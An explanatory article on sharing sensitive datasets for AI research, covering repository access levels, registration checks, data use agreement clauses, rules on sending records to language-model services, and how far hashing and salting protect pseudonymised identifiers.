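# Sharing sensitive datasets for AI research: registration, anonymisation and agreements not to redistribute

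## What controlled access to a research dataset is

Controlled access is a way of sharing a research dataset in which the organisation that stores the data, called a repository, releases them only to people it has approved. Those people must accept a contract called a data use agreement, or a licence in some repositories. They promise, among other things, not to pass the data on and not to identify the people in them. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) uses many such datasets because models that read medical notes or detect fraud are usually trained on real notes and records of real fraud, and publishing those can hurt people.

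Withholding data also has a drawback, because other researchers cannot properly test a result without the data behind it. The University of Reading's *Research data management*, a guide for its staff and students, therefore asks them to share individual records, not just totals and averages, and to keep data "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Medical research often falls short of this. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026), a study of papers on AI in healthcare, found that about 60–70% of papers at three specialist conferences used public datasets, compared with 25% in PubMed, the general index of medical literature. The count relied on dataset names, so it probably missed some lesser-known public datasets, but it would have to have missed a great many to explain the gap.

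Controlled access lets outsiders check a study, but they have to complete paperwork first. *A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026), a study of software that measures brain scans, uses three collections of scans and releases no participant-level files from them. Anyone who wants to repeat the work applies for access to the same collections, accepts their terms and regenerates the files on their own machine.

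### Reasons to restrict a dataset

The repository PhysioNet restricts access to MIMIC, a collection of hospital records widely used in medical AI, to protect patients' privacy. Its staff check each researcher's identity and interest in the data before granting access, as PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains. According to the Reading guide, anonymised data may still be too risky to publish if it covers a small and distinctive group, such as people with a rare disease in one area, or if identification is unlikely but would do great harm.

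Other data are dangerous because of what a reader could do with them. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a university research group, collects posts from underground forums. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports a collection of more than 129 million posts from 40 forums and about 15,000 malware samples. A tutorial that helps a criminologist study how beginners learn to steal passwords can also teach a beginner to steal them. The Centre therefore shares its data under legal agreements meant to prevent misuse. In slides about the scheme, Clayton describes a contract between Cambridge and the researcher's institution, and insists that the data must be used to tackle cybercrime.

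Test questions need protection even when publishing them would harm no one, because a model that saw them in training can score well from memory. Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models trained to continue text, before any later tuning) by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them continue the text. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with the reference solutions. For GPQA-Main, a set of science questions, the figure was 34.6%. None of this text was in the prompt. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first of the four to last. That correction is harsh, since the model might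 have solved some of those questions unaided, but the word-for-word copying is hard to explain unless the model saw the questions in training.

Many benchmark makers now publish one set of questions and hold back another, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its whole test set private and releases only illustrative examples, on the grounds that developers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it. This is stricter than controlled access, because outsiders cannot see the test questions even if they apply.

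### From open download to secure platform

Repositories sort their datasets into access levels. The UK Data Service's *Access levels and conditions*, from Britain's main repository for social science data, lists three: open, safeguarded and controlled. The Service uses "controlled" only for data that never leave its own computers, but in the more general sense, a dataset is under controlled access whenever somebody has to approve the applicant. The safeguarded level ranges from surveys that any registered user can download to ones that need the depositor's permission and a separate signed agreement.

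| Level | Who gets in | Where the data go | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | The user's computer | Most of PhysioNet |
| Registered download | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms | The user's computer | Ordinary safeguarded surveys at the UK Data Service |
| Credentialed or specially licensed download | People whose identity, training or project someone has reviewed | The user's computer, under conditions | MIMIC; Cambridge's forum posts |
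| Secure research platform | Trained and accredited researchers with an approved project | Nowhere; only checked results leave | The UK Data Service's SecureLab |

In practice, the levels of access overlap. On Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and datasets, a dataset's owner can require visitors to give contact details and accept conditions before they get access. At least one owner also requires a certificate from the same research ethics course that PhysioNet uses. For *WELD* (2025), a dataset of emotions recorded in a workplace, a three-person committee reads each proposal and may release only part of the data, such as daily totals or a limited range of dates.

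Access takes longer to get at the stricter levels. PhysioNet usually approves people in one to two weeks, but for secure platforms, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *ReLEAF*, cite waits of 8–15 months at three British providers of health data. At the less strict levels, analyses are less accurate if the repository disguises the data well enough to share with strangers. The same paper cites a trial in which researchers analysed artificial records that a program had generated from real educational data under a strict mathematical privacy guarantee. Only 36% of their analyses held up on the real records.

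Ito and colleagues also sort the levels of access by what is trusted, which is algorithms for open data and researchers for secure platforms. Trust in researchers seems to describe downloads better than secure platforms. On SecureLab, researchers cannot copy or download anything, the system records all activity, and two trained members of staff check every result before releasing it. None of these constraints apply to a researcher who has downloaded a file.

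### The five parts of a scheme based on trust

A scheme that gives researchers their own copy of the data typically combines registration, anonymisation and an agreement on use. Applicants register by stating who they are, where they work and what they want the data for. The repository checks these details, and PhysioNet, for instance, may write to a referee. Registration gives the repository a named person to hold to the agreement. Before release, the repository anonymises the data by removing names and blurring or dropping other details that could identify someone, which limits the damage if the agreement is broken. The agreement forbids redistribution and re-identification, and usually any use beyond the stated purpose.

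A citation duty obliges users to name the dataset in what they publish. This credits the people who collected the data and lets the repository see how it was used. The remaining part is the repository's own stock of products made from the restricted data. At Cambridge, the Centre has trained classifiers that label forum posts by type, author's intent and kind of crime. It also runs PostCog, a web tool for searching the posts and filtering them by those labels. Because the Centre maintains these products itself, criminologists who cannot set up a database can still use the collection, and each team has less need to build and store its own version.

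The repository handles registration and anonymisation and runs its own tools. It depends on users to keep the agreement not to redistribute the data and to meet the citation requirement, since they work on computers it cannot monitor.

### One student, from application to deletion

A doctoral student at a British university might want to train a model that predicts which households will fall into debt. The UK Data Service holds the survey she needs under a Special Licence, the strictest terms on which it allows downloads. The Service's *Research data handling and security guide for users* (2026) sets out most of the steps that follow.

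She reads the conditions in the catalogue, logs in with her university account, registers her project and accepts the End User Licence, which binds everyone who uses the Service's restricted data. She then fills in a further application, which the survey's depositor or a nominee must approve, and signs a second agreement. The Service may ask a senior colleague to vouch for her. If she plans to match individual households in the survey with those in another source, she must declare it at this point.

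Once she has approval, she downloads the files to a university-owned machine, because the licence rules out personal devices. She encrypts them when she is not using them, sets the screen to lock after at most fifteen minutes, and opens the data only at the address she declared. Her supervisor must join the project and complete the same steps before looking through the records with her. The licence forbids pasting records into an online AI assistant without the Service's written agreement. She may use a model that runs entirely on the university machine if she keeps to the other conditions.

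When she writes up her results, she checks her own tables. No cell may be based on only one or two cases, and the guide advises a threshold of ten where several tables come from the same source. She leaves out maximum and minimum values because each describes a single household. She cites the survey by its DOI, a permanent identifier, and sends the Service the details of her paper. If she thinks of a different use for the data halfway through, she registers a new project and asks for permission again.

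Access usually lasts two to five years. A month before hers runs out, the Service sends her a data destruction form. She overwrites every copy, including backups and any dataset she derived from the survey, shreds the printouts, keeps her code and returns the form. If she cheats, the Service can inspect the premises, take legal action or cut off her whole university. But it normally has only her form as evidence that she deleted the data.

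### Personal, de-identified, pseudonymous and anonymous data

British data protection law applies to personal data, which Loughborough University's *How identifiable is your data?* defines as any information about an identified or identifiable living person. De-identified data have had names and other direct identifiers removed, but the people in them may still be identifiable. According to the law firm DWF, re-identifying them without the consent of the organisation responsible for the data has been a crime in the UK since the Data Protection Act 2018. In pseudonymous data, a code replaces each name and stays the same across a person's records, so a researcher can follow one patient from visit to visit. Whoever holds the key can turn the codes back into names, so for them the data remain personal. The law does not apply to anonymous data.

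Deciding whether data are anonymous takes judgement, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, offers a test. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, which is under review after a change in the law in 2025, tells organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder". This is a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, such as an estranged partner, a journalist or a researcher trying to prove a point. The intruder can use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots, and can question people who may know more. The data count as anonymous if such a person is not reasonably likely to succeed. The law does not require the risk to be zero, and a lucky guess does not count as identification.

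One of the ICO's examples is a table that gives only an age band and a district for each of six hospital patients with COVID-19. If the table dates from the first week of admissions, when young patients were rare, the one person in their twenties may still be easy to match with a news report.

Whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The same file can be personal data for a hospital that keeps the key and anonymous for a university that has no realistic way of getting the key. For the same reason, the ICO lets organisations that release data to a defined group count contracts and access controls in their assessment, and says that good controls may allow them to leave in more detail. The anonymity of a shared dataset can therefore depend partly on the agreement under which it is shared. If a copy leaks, people who never signed the agreement can read the same detail, and the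 original assessment does not cover them.

Many British repositories make access decisions using the Five Safes, a framework that began at the Office for National Statistics, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework?*. Its five questions are whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers can be trusted, how much the data disclose, whether the setting prevents misuse, and whether the outputs could identify anyone. Its proponents want all five judged together, because a weak answer to one can be acceptable if the others are strong. Government guidance of July 2026 on human genomic data builds on the framework. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) called the guidance timely after concerns about data from UK Biobank, a large health study.

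### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether such schemes work is uneven. Agreements are easy to find and read, but they record only what people promised. Researchers can prove a mathematical limit on what outsiders learn from some kinds of release, such as the artificial records that Ito and colleagues describe. Replacing identifiers with codes, or releasing only a sample of the records, carries no such guarantee, because an outsider may still match what remains with other sources. The ICO gives the example of film ratings that Netflix published as anonymous in 2006. Researchers used the Internet Movie Database to pick out the records of known users. For codes and samples, researchers can only calculate how much an outsider could work out under stated assumptions about what that outsider already knows. Experiments in which researchers try to put names to records are convincing mainly when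 they succeed, because a failed attempt may only mean that the team lacked the right outside source.

Usage records and surveys show who uses the data and what for, but with important gaps. Pankow and colleagues found 131 publications that used the Cambridge data, mostly by searching for the Centre's name, which its agreement obliges authors to mention. This search misses most authors who didn't mention the Centre, so the count cannot show how many people comply. Their survey went to 452 people who had signed an agreement; 74 of the invitations bounced and 44 people completed it, or about 12% of those it reached. The survey did not include anyone the Centre had refused or who gave up before signing.

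Counts of leaked copies are minimums because they miss copies in places searchers can't access. Case reports of breaches are the best source on how a scheme fails, step by step, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many datasets researchers held over the same years without a leak.

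## Who may register and what the agreements say

A repository that gives out copies of a dataset has most of its control over it before the download, when it can still refuse access. Four repositories with similar aims use that control in quite different ways.

### What the checks establish

Researchers who want to use MIMIC, PhysioNet's hospital records, first take a course on research with human subjects and send in the certificate. According to the MIMIC website, students and postdoctoral researchers must also name their supervisor. Other applicants must name a referee if their organisation's website doesn't list them, and they may not name themselves as the referee.

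The certificate shows that the applicant finished a course, and a referee can confirm that the applicant works where they claim to. PhysioNet learns much less about intentions, because applicants have to give only the "general purpose" of their work, and someone planning to sell the records could describe a respectable one. After approval, the user signs each dataset's agreement with a click, so one successful application can give access to several collections.

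The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre accepts only academics and relies on their institutions, with which it signs its contracts. According to *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of efforts to force an extremist forum offline, the Centre developed its procedures with legal academics, university lawyers and outside counsel so that it could share data across several legal systems. Licensees automatically receive each new snapshot of the data and must tell the Centre who is using it, according to Wilson, Vu and colleagues (2024) in *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism*. By 2022 the Centre had shared its main forum collection with 170 researchers at 39 institutions. Pankow and colleagues counted 473 scholars in 31 countries under the Centre's agreements in 2025.

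An academic post doesn't prove good character, but it shows that the applicant has an employer with lawyers and a reputation to lose, which probably deters more misuse than any paperwork. Requiring one excludes independent researchers and analysts at security companies, however well they know the forums. Because approved users receive new snapshots automatically, the Centre is also approving them for material it has not yet collected.

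PublicnEUro, a Danish repository of brain scans, also checks the applicant's country, because European law restricts sending personal data abroad. Pernet, Heunis and colleagues (2026) explain in *PublicnEUro* that applicants confirm their email address and affiliation, and staff verify their identity. The hospital or university that deposited a dataset decides whether to share it only within the EU, also with countries whose privacy law the EU considers adequate, or worldwide. Where the law requires it, the applicant's institution must first sign the EU's standard contractual clauses for such transfers. Users request each dataset separately and accept its own agreement. The depositor chooses whether requests that meet the conditions are approved automatically or reviewed by a person. After approval, the system issues a link that expires, and it records who downloaded what.

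This gives the depositor a good record of each download, but a user in Copenhagen can still copy the files anywhere. Checking users by hand is also easy at PublicnEUro's present size. In October 2026 it had 31 verified users and was registering about five more a month.

AI-READI, an American project that collects data on type 2 diabetes, wanted something quicker. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, describe a process with five layers and no committee:

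1. The user logs in through CILogon, a service that passes on a name, email address and affiliation from the user's own institution.
2. The user reads and accepts a licence.
3. The user attests to its main requirements word by word.
4. The user describes the intended research, and the project posts the description on the dataset's public page with the user's full name.
5. The system adds a watermark to every file, unique to that user, so that the project can trace a leaked copy.

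The process covers a reduced dataset that excludes postcodes, genetic sequences, health records, medications, sex and race. Users need a separate agreement to access the full data. By April 2025 the project had logged 422 instances of access.

Hallaj and colleagues don't expect any single layer to hold, and they compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. That works best when the layers fail for different reasons, but several of these depend on the login. Somebody with a stolen university account could pass the first four layers in one sitting, and the watermark would then identify the account's owner instead of the thief. The login also can't verify most people outside academia. The public statement is useful because participants can read what strangers plan to do with their data, but its author could lie. The watermark helps only after someone finds a leaked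 copy, and converting the files to another format might remove it.

A committee can examine the project itself more closely, though even a careful one sees only a plan. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) concerns software that links suspected traffickers' adverts by writing style. Its datasets are available only after an ethics committee has compared the applicant's plans with the purpose of the data. *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014) reports that reviewers at IPUMS, an archive of census records, turned down about a third of applications. Some of those refusals may not reflect distrust, because IPUMS also considered whether the data suited the project.

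### Identification, sharing and security

PhysioNet's Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement, version 1.5.0, has ten short clauses. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022), for a study of 500,000 British volunteers, is many times longer. Much of the extra length covers situations that PhysioNet leaves to the user's judgement. Applicants cannot negotiate UK Biobank's terms, and once approved they have 90 days to sign the agreement and pay the access charges.

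The first PhysioNet clause reads, "I will not attempt to identify any individual or institution" in the data, so it protects hospitals as well as patients. UK Biobank forbids identifying participants, directly or indirectly, or contacting them. Other biobanks go further and restrict linking the records to other sources. China Kadoorie Biobank's *CKB data sharing agreement template* bans any link not described in the approved application, and its ban on identification covers the dead as well as the living. MRC Uganda's *UMIC data access agreement* bans links that could identify donors, even links to data that anyone can download.

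A rule on linking datasets may be easier to enforce than a rule on identifying people, because a merged file is itself evidence of a breach, while proving that a user tried to identify someone requires evidence of intent. But a lot of honest research depends on merging files. PhysioNet's agreement has no separate rule on linking. Its ten clauses also make no exception for researchers who want to test how well the anonymisation works, so on a plain reading such a test would break the agreement.

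Users sometimes identify people by accident. A PhysioNet user who finds a detail that might identify someone must email its location to the repository. A UK Biobank user who recognises a participant must report how it happened, and must not tell anyone else or contact the participant. Users must also report any suspected security incident or "near miss" to UK Biobank within 24 hours, even if the investigation is unfinished. The PhysioNet agreement has no equivalent duty to report security incidents, such as a stolen laptop.

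PhysioNet users agree that "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else", so even close colleagues must apply separately. UK Biobank lets a team at the approved institution work on one copy, along with affiliates and outside processors that the institution appoints. It forbids the institution to "share, sub-license, disclose, transfer, sell, gift or supply" the data to anyone else. It allows papers to include some supporting data but no participant-level data. AI-READI's licence, as Hallaj and colleagues describe it, allows sharing with collaborators at the same institution. AI-READI (2025) has since issued version 2.0 of the licence, which also has strong requirements on sharing.

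PhysioNet's rule means more applications, but it gives PhysioNet the name of every authorised user. UK Biobank's rule is more practical for a large laboratory, although it leaves much of the day-to-day control to the institution.

The security clauses differ mainly in how easily anyone could check compliance. PhysioNet users promise "all reasonable and prudent care", which is hard to check because the users decide what it means. UK Biobank lists security measures in an annex, and the lead researcher signs to confirm that they are in place. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reproduces a more concrete contract, under which a company gave a university data for research on hiring. The university must use encrypted, password-protected devices and keep a list of the people with access, along with a log of that access, which an inspector could ask to see.

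### Purpose, credit and code

PhysioNet limits its data to lawful scientific research, and a user who has finished one study can apparently start another without asking permission. UK Biobank allows its data to be used only for a single approved project. It doesn't normally approve papers, but it asks for a copy at least two weeks before publication. Researchers must also warn it of findings likely to cause controversy, and it may then make recommendations, including publicly.

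Some agreements forbid specific uses of the data. The agreement for *WELD*, a dataset of emotions recorded in an office, prohibits using the data to decide anyone's hiring, pay or dismissal, or to train surveillance systems. That seems sensible for records of employees' faces, because an employer could use them to do harm without breaking a rule on re-identification.

None of PhysioNet's ten clauses requires a citation. UK Biobank asks researchers to include its name in the title or abstract of every publication, and a fixed sentence with their application number in the acknowledgements. The number lets UK Biobank match a paper to a project, which a mention of the dataset alone would not. Cambridge's licensees must report their publications. Usage records are better evidence than the agreements of how many authors comply with these duties.

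PhysioNet requires users who publish results to put the code that produced them in a repository open to researchers, so that anyone else with access to the data can rerun the analysis. UK Biobank requires the scripts and the data underlying the findings, normally within six months of publication, and may pass them on to others. Both requirements make results easier to check, but publishing code can break the rule against sharing data, because a script or notebook can easily contain a few patients' records that its author forgot to remove.

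### Deletion and penalties

The PhysioNet agreement has no end date and no deletion clause. Either side may end it at any time, but the user's obligations continue afterwards. A former user may therefore be able to keep the files indefinitely, as long as they keep them secure and don't share them.

Under the hiring-data contract, the university must destroy every copy once it has achieved the purpose or abandoned the project. UK Biobank can demand return or destruction as soon as an institution breaks the main rules on use, sharing or identification. Its users must also act when a participant withdraws and wants no further use of their data. Under *WELD*'s similar arrangement, data holders receive an updated list of withdrawn pseudonyms within 30 days. AI-READI warns participants before they join that data already shared may stay in circulation if they withdraw. This is less generous but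 probably more realistic, since no repository can delete copies from other people's backups.

The written penalties are mild compared with the possible harm. PhysioNet's ten clauses mention only one, ending the agreement. UK Biobank can terminate at once for a serious breach. If an institution misses its annual report, it can't download anything new until it delivers one, and after three months UK Biobank may bar it from further applications. IPUMS had the longest list of penalties in 2014: professional censure, loss of employment, civil prosecution and sanctions against the researcher's institution. An archive can't dismiss another organisation's staff, so some of those threats depended on the employer's cooperation.

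### Chat logs, and licences that let data travel

Conversations with chatbots can be as revealing as medical notes, but their licences have been less consistent. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng et al. describe their collection of real conversations as publicly available, though its licence is much stricter than that suggests. *Value Portrait* (2025) and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), which both used the data, summarise the licence terms in almost the same words. Users may not try to identify anyone or infer sensitive personal details, and may not distribute, disclose or transfer the data to third parties. They may use the data commercially, whereas PhysioNet's restriction of MIMIC to scientific research seems to rule that out.

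*WildChat*, another collection of a million conversations, includes each user's state and country and a hashed version of their internet address. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) first released it under its own ImpACT licences. According to AI2's guide to the licences, anyone who redistributes the material must include the restrictions on use in an enforceable agreement with the next recipient and pass on the credit.

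WildChat's terms appear to have loosened since. Empirical Economics of AI's *WildChat* entry, in a directory of datasets, gives the licence as ODC-BY, an open licence for databases. The directory's entries are still being verified and it gives no date for a change, but AI2 has moved another of its datasets, Dolma, from ImpACT to ODC-BY. AI2's announcement of that move, *Making a switch*, says that anyone may copy and redistribute the data with attribution, and that people who downloaded it under the old licence may use the new one. Terms are much harder to tighten than to loosen, because people already hold copies under the open licence.

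Some researchers are more careful than a licence requires. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and a third collection, released labels and statistics without the text of the messages, apart from two de-identified excerpts. Readers who want the conversations must go to the original releases and accept the terms there, which is possible only while those releases stay online.

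Harvard University offers brain-imaging data on terms that explicitly allow users to pass on the original data and anything derived from it, provided they use the same terms and their ethics committee agrees. Users may not try to identify or contact the people in the data, and they must cite the relevant papers, even on a poster. The *Research Use of Data Agreement v1.0*, a general-purpose contract posted by the Swiss research institute Idiap, has a similar structure. In it, the data provider promises not to sue later recipients who keep to the agreement's terms.

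| Terms | Who accepts them | Who else may have the data | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet | The individual user | Nobody without their own approval | Lawful scientific research |
| UK Biobank (2022) | The institution | Its own researchers, affiliates and appointed processors | One approved project |
| Cambridge Cybercrime Centre | The institution | People whose access the licensee reports | Tackling cybercrime |
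| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The user | No third parties | Research and commercial development |
| Harvard University | The individual user | Anyone who receives the data on the same terms | Subject to the rules of the user's institution |

If redistribution is allowed, a laboratory can give a new partner the exact files behind a result, and the data can outlive the repository. But the original provider no longer knows who has the data. UK Biobank has a list of its users, so it can notify them when a participant withdraws. A provider whose data have passed through three laboratories would not know whom to notify. Harvard's stated penalty, loss of access to its data, also means little to someone who got a copy from a colleague.

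### Whom the agreement binds

Someone who clicks to accept an agreement makes the promise personally. PhysioNet (2026) also publishes its terms as a licence between the person requesting the data and the MIT Laboratory for Computational Physiology, so the person's university is not a party. If a postdoctoral researcher leaks the records, the laboratory's claim under the contract is against the researcher, who probably can't pay for much of the damage, but the duties still apply if the researcher changes jobs.

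UK Biobank contracts with the institution. The lead researcher signs too, but only to confirm having "read and understood" the terms, and is not a party. The institution is responsible for the lead researcher, the rest of the team, its affiliates and any outside processor, but not for collaborators at other institutions. Under UK Biobank's earlier *Material Transfer Agreement for data and/or samples* (2012), the lead researcher was also a party. The newer arrangement places liability on the institution, which has the money and the computer security staff. However, the people who handle the data make no contractual promise to UK Biobank themselves, so UK Biobank relies on their employer to discipline them.

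Some repositories try to bind both the researcher and the institution. MRC Uganda's agreement names the two in the same clauses. AI-READI addresses its licence to institutions and has individuals type out an attestation word by word, in the hope that this makes them take it seriously. It's unclear whether a researcher can commit a whole university by clicking to accept. Under AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), acceptance covers any organisation that the user "purports" to represent, but a user can claim to represent a university without having the authority to sign for it.

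These agreements don't bind people who never accepted them. If a PhysioNet user mistakenly uploads a folder of patient records to a public website, the user has broken the agreement, but someone who downloads the folder has not, because they never agreed to anything. The same would be true if a university had signed. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, a blog post about a different contract, Hartford writes that terms of use apply to the user who accepts them and create no obligation that "sticks" to the data. A blog post is not legal authority, but this is the ordinary rule for contracts. AI2's licence is written to cover anyone who even accesses the material, but a court would probably want some sign that the person had seen the terms.

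Other laws may still apply to someone who finds a copy. Re-identifying de-identified data without permission can be a crime in Britain. UK Biobank also asserts intellectual property rights in its data, and those rights don't depend on a signature. Such claims vary by country, and the repository has to find the person first. Its quickest option is often to ask the website hosting the copy to remove it.

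### Sending records to a language model

Researchers can also break an agreement without meaning to share anything. Someone who wants a chatbot to summarise a patient's discharge note may paste it into a web page or send it through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. Either way, the text goes to the servers of a company that has not applied to PhysioNet for access. The company may store the text, train later models on it, or let staff read it to look for abuse.

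In its April 2023 notice *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, PhysioNet told users that the ban on sharing data covers sending it through a company's API or using it in ChatGPT. It suggested four services with better terms: OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Bedrock, Gemini on Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude. PhysioNet required Azure users to opt out of human review because their agreement with PhysioNet gave them no right to let Microsoft process the data to detect abuse.

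PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services*, a notice of 24 September 2025, sets out the current conditions. It also covers datasets derived from MIMIC and does not list suggested services. PhysioNet now strongly recommends running models on the researcher's own equipment. Outside services must not retain the data. Researchers should verify before using a service that its settings rule out retention, training on the data and human review, and keep checking because companies change their policies without notice. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may still keep data through internal logging or temporary copies. Researchers shouldn't use a service if they can't fully verify what it does.

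There is some tension in this position. If sending records to another company is sharing, it's sharing whether or not the company deletes them afterwards. But the MIMIC website itself recommends working with the data on a cloud service, so PhysioNet can't object to all use of another company's computers. The distinction seems to be whether the company only supplies the computers or also looks at the data. A cloud provider that rents out a machine has no reason to look at what is on it, and a model service comes close to that if it doesn't keep the records, learn from them or show them to its staff. However, only the company can see whether it meets those conditions. PhysioNet states that it can't verify outside services and doesn't endorse any. It leaves responsibility with the researcher, who can read the company's policy but can't inspect its servers.

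Other agreements use contracts for this. The hiring-data agreement bars outside companies from processing the data until the parties have signed a data processing agreement. UK Biobank's 2022 terms let the institution appoint outside processors and make it liable for what they do. Either approach gives someone a legal claim if the model company misuses the records, which a privacy setting may not. Contracts take longer to arrange, however, so a doctoral student with a deadline may choose the privacy setting instead. Sharing a model trained on restricted data can also release records, because the model may have memorised them.

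### Clauses that let a repository check

A few of these clauses would produce evidence of what users did. UK Biobank and China Kadoorie Biobank require annual reports, the hiring-data contract requires an access log, and PublicnEUro keeps its own record of downloads. UK Biobank also has the right to audit the deletion of downloaded data, and plans to do so for completed and terminated projects. However, users write the annual reports that are meant to check them, and an auditor can confirm that a file is gone from a known server but not that no other copy exists.

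IPUMS argued that abuse was unlikely because ethics boards supervise researchers, who have little to gain from identifying anyone and would risk their reputations by doing so, and because there had been few allegations of misuse of this kind of data by 2014. The argument about incentives is fair for most academics. The lack of allegations is weaker evidence, because someone has to notice a breach before anyone can allege it, and misuse of a copy on a private computer is hard to notice.

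An agreement does not show that institutions comply with it. By 2022, UK Biobank's agreement prohibited institutions from selling the data. In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered an offer to sell participants' data in China. In a letter that UK Biobank (2026) published, the chair of its oversight committee called this a serious breach of the agreement with the research institutions involved.

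## What hashing and sampling can protect in theory

If someone breaks an agreement and passes the files on, the people in them are protected only by what the repository did to the data before release. Repositories commonly replace names, account numbers and internet addresses with codes, and some release only a sample of the people they hold data on. How much either measure hides depends on what an intruder already knows, and can be calculated for each case with fairly simple mathematics.

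### Hashing a small set of inputs

A hash function turns any input, such as an email address, into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to run a good hash function backwards. In an example from staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one hash function turns the fictional phone number 123-456-7890 into a string of 32 letters and digits starting with 2813448c. Because such strings look random, companies have often described data labelled with them as anonymous.

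If there are few enough possible inputs, an intruder can hash every one and look for the code they want, without having to run the function backwards. An IPv4 internet address has 32 bits, so there are 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in about 4 seconds. Nine-digit US Social Security numbers take one second, and a century of birth dates takes less than a thousandth of a second. A longer hash makes no difference, because the intruder is guessing inputs.

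Email addresses are too varied to list in full, but a recipient may already have a list that includes the ones in the dataset. Any company with its own customer list can hash the addresses on it and compare the results with the hashes it receives. The FTC alleged in a 2023 case that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of its users, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing.

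The same weakness affects research data. How well hashing hides the internet addresses in WildChat depends on whether its makers added a secret value before hashing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of European privacy regulators, covers such cases in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026. Under the guidelines, a dataset is plainly not anonymous if someone can easily reverse its pseudonyms to discover an identifier.

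### Salts, secret keys and destroyed keys

A salt is a random string that the repository adds to an input before hashing it, which makes precomputed tables of hashes useless. But a salt is not necessarily secret, and if the whole dataset uses one salt that the intruder can see, they can compute a new table in another 4 seconds.

Using a different salt for each record slows down an intruder who wants to decode every record. Decoding a million records would take the same machine about 50 days. But an intruder looking for one person whose address they know needs only one guess per record. That is a million hashes, which take a thousandth of a second. Different salts also give one person's records different codes, so researchers can no longer follow that person over time.

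Repositories can also choose a deliberately slow hash function, of the kind websites use to store passwords. If each guess takes a tenth of a second, trying every IPv4 address takes nearly 14 years on one processor, but about five days on a thousand. A slow hash therefore protects better against a casual intruder than against one who can pay for many processors.

A keyed hash depends on a secret key as well as the input. Without the key, outsiders cannot test their guesses, however few possible inputs there are. The billion-a-second machine would take about 10^22 years to find a random 128-bit key by trial. The key must be random, though. If a repository used the date of processing as its key, an intruder who could recognise their own record would have to try only 3,650 dates to cover ten years. The date that reproduced their own code would be the key, and they could use it to decode everybody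 else's.

Whoever has the key can rebuild the whole table of addresses in seconds. Anyone who can submit addresses to the repository's system and see the resulting codes can do the same without knowing the key. A keyed hash therefore protects people from outsiders, but not from the repository's staff or a thief who breaks into its computers.

Many studies give each participant a random number instead of a hash. UKRI's *Identifiability, anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2019), guidance from Britain's public research funder, describes this as common practice. Researchers keep the list that links numbers to people physically separate from the data. An intruder cannot compute a random number from a name, so the codes alone do not identify anyone. But the list names everyone in the study, so it needs at least as much protection as a hashing key.

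If the repository destroys every copy of the key or the list, even its own staff can't turn the codes back into identifiers. Nobody can later steal the key or list, or force the repository to hand it over. However, the repository can no longer add next year's records under the same codes or find the records of a participant who withdraws. Destroying the key or list also achieves little if the repository keeps the original files, because someone could match them to the coded files by their contents.

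A long-running health study can't easily accept those drawbacks. UK Biobank adds new data about its participants for years and has to act when they withdraw. According to DNAnexus' *Data structure*, the documentation for UK Biobank's research platform, some genetic files have a placeholder such as W000001 in place of a withdrawn participant's code. UK Biobank can make that change only because it still knows which code belongs to whom.

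### Records that share a pseudonym

A code that stays the same links all of one person's records, even if nobody can reverse it. In 2015 the FTC brought a case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers by the hardware addresses of their phones. Nomi hashed each address before storing it, but the FTC argued that the result was "still a persistent unique identifier". The company could recognise a returning shopper without knowing the shopper's name.

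The EDPB counts that as identification, because it defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. Re-identification in the narrower sense, working out which real person a record describes, takes another step, but a long record makes that step easier. In one of the EDPB's examples, an app removes all direct identifiers and groups its location data into a 24-hour track for each user. If a user spends every weekday night in one residential building and every working day in one office, the track reveals their home and workplace, which is much more than a single location from it would reveal.

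A repository could prevent this by giving each person a new pseudonym every day, but that would ruin many studies. A researcher who wants to know how often patients relapse, or how a beginner on a crime forum becomes a professional, needs to follow the same person over a long period.

### Network addresses that keep their structure

Ordinary keyed hashing hides which internet addresses begin with the same digits, which researchers on computer networks often need to know. Organisations receive addresses in blocks, so machines whose addresses begin with the same digits usually belong to the same network. Someone studying how malicious software spreads may want to see that fifty infected machines were on the same network, without learning whose they were.

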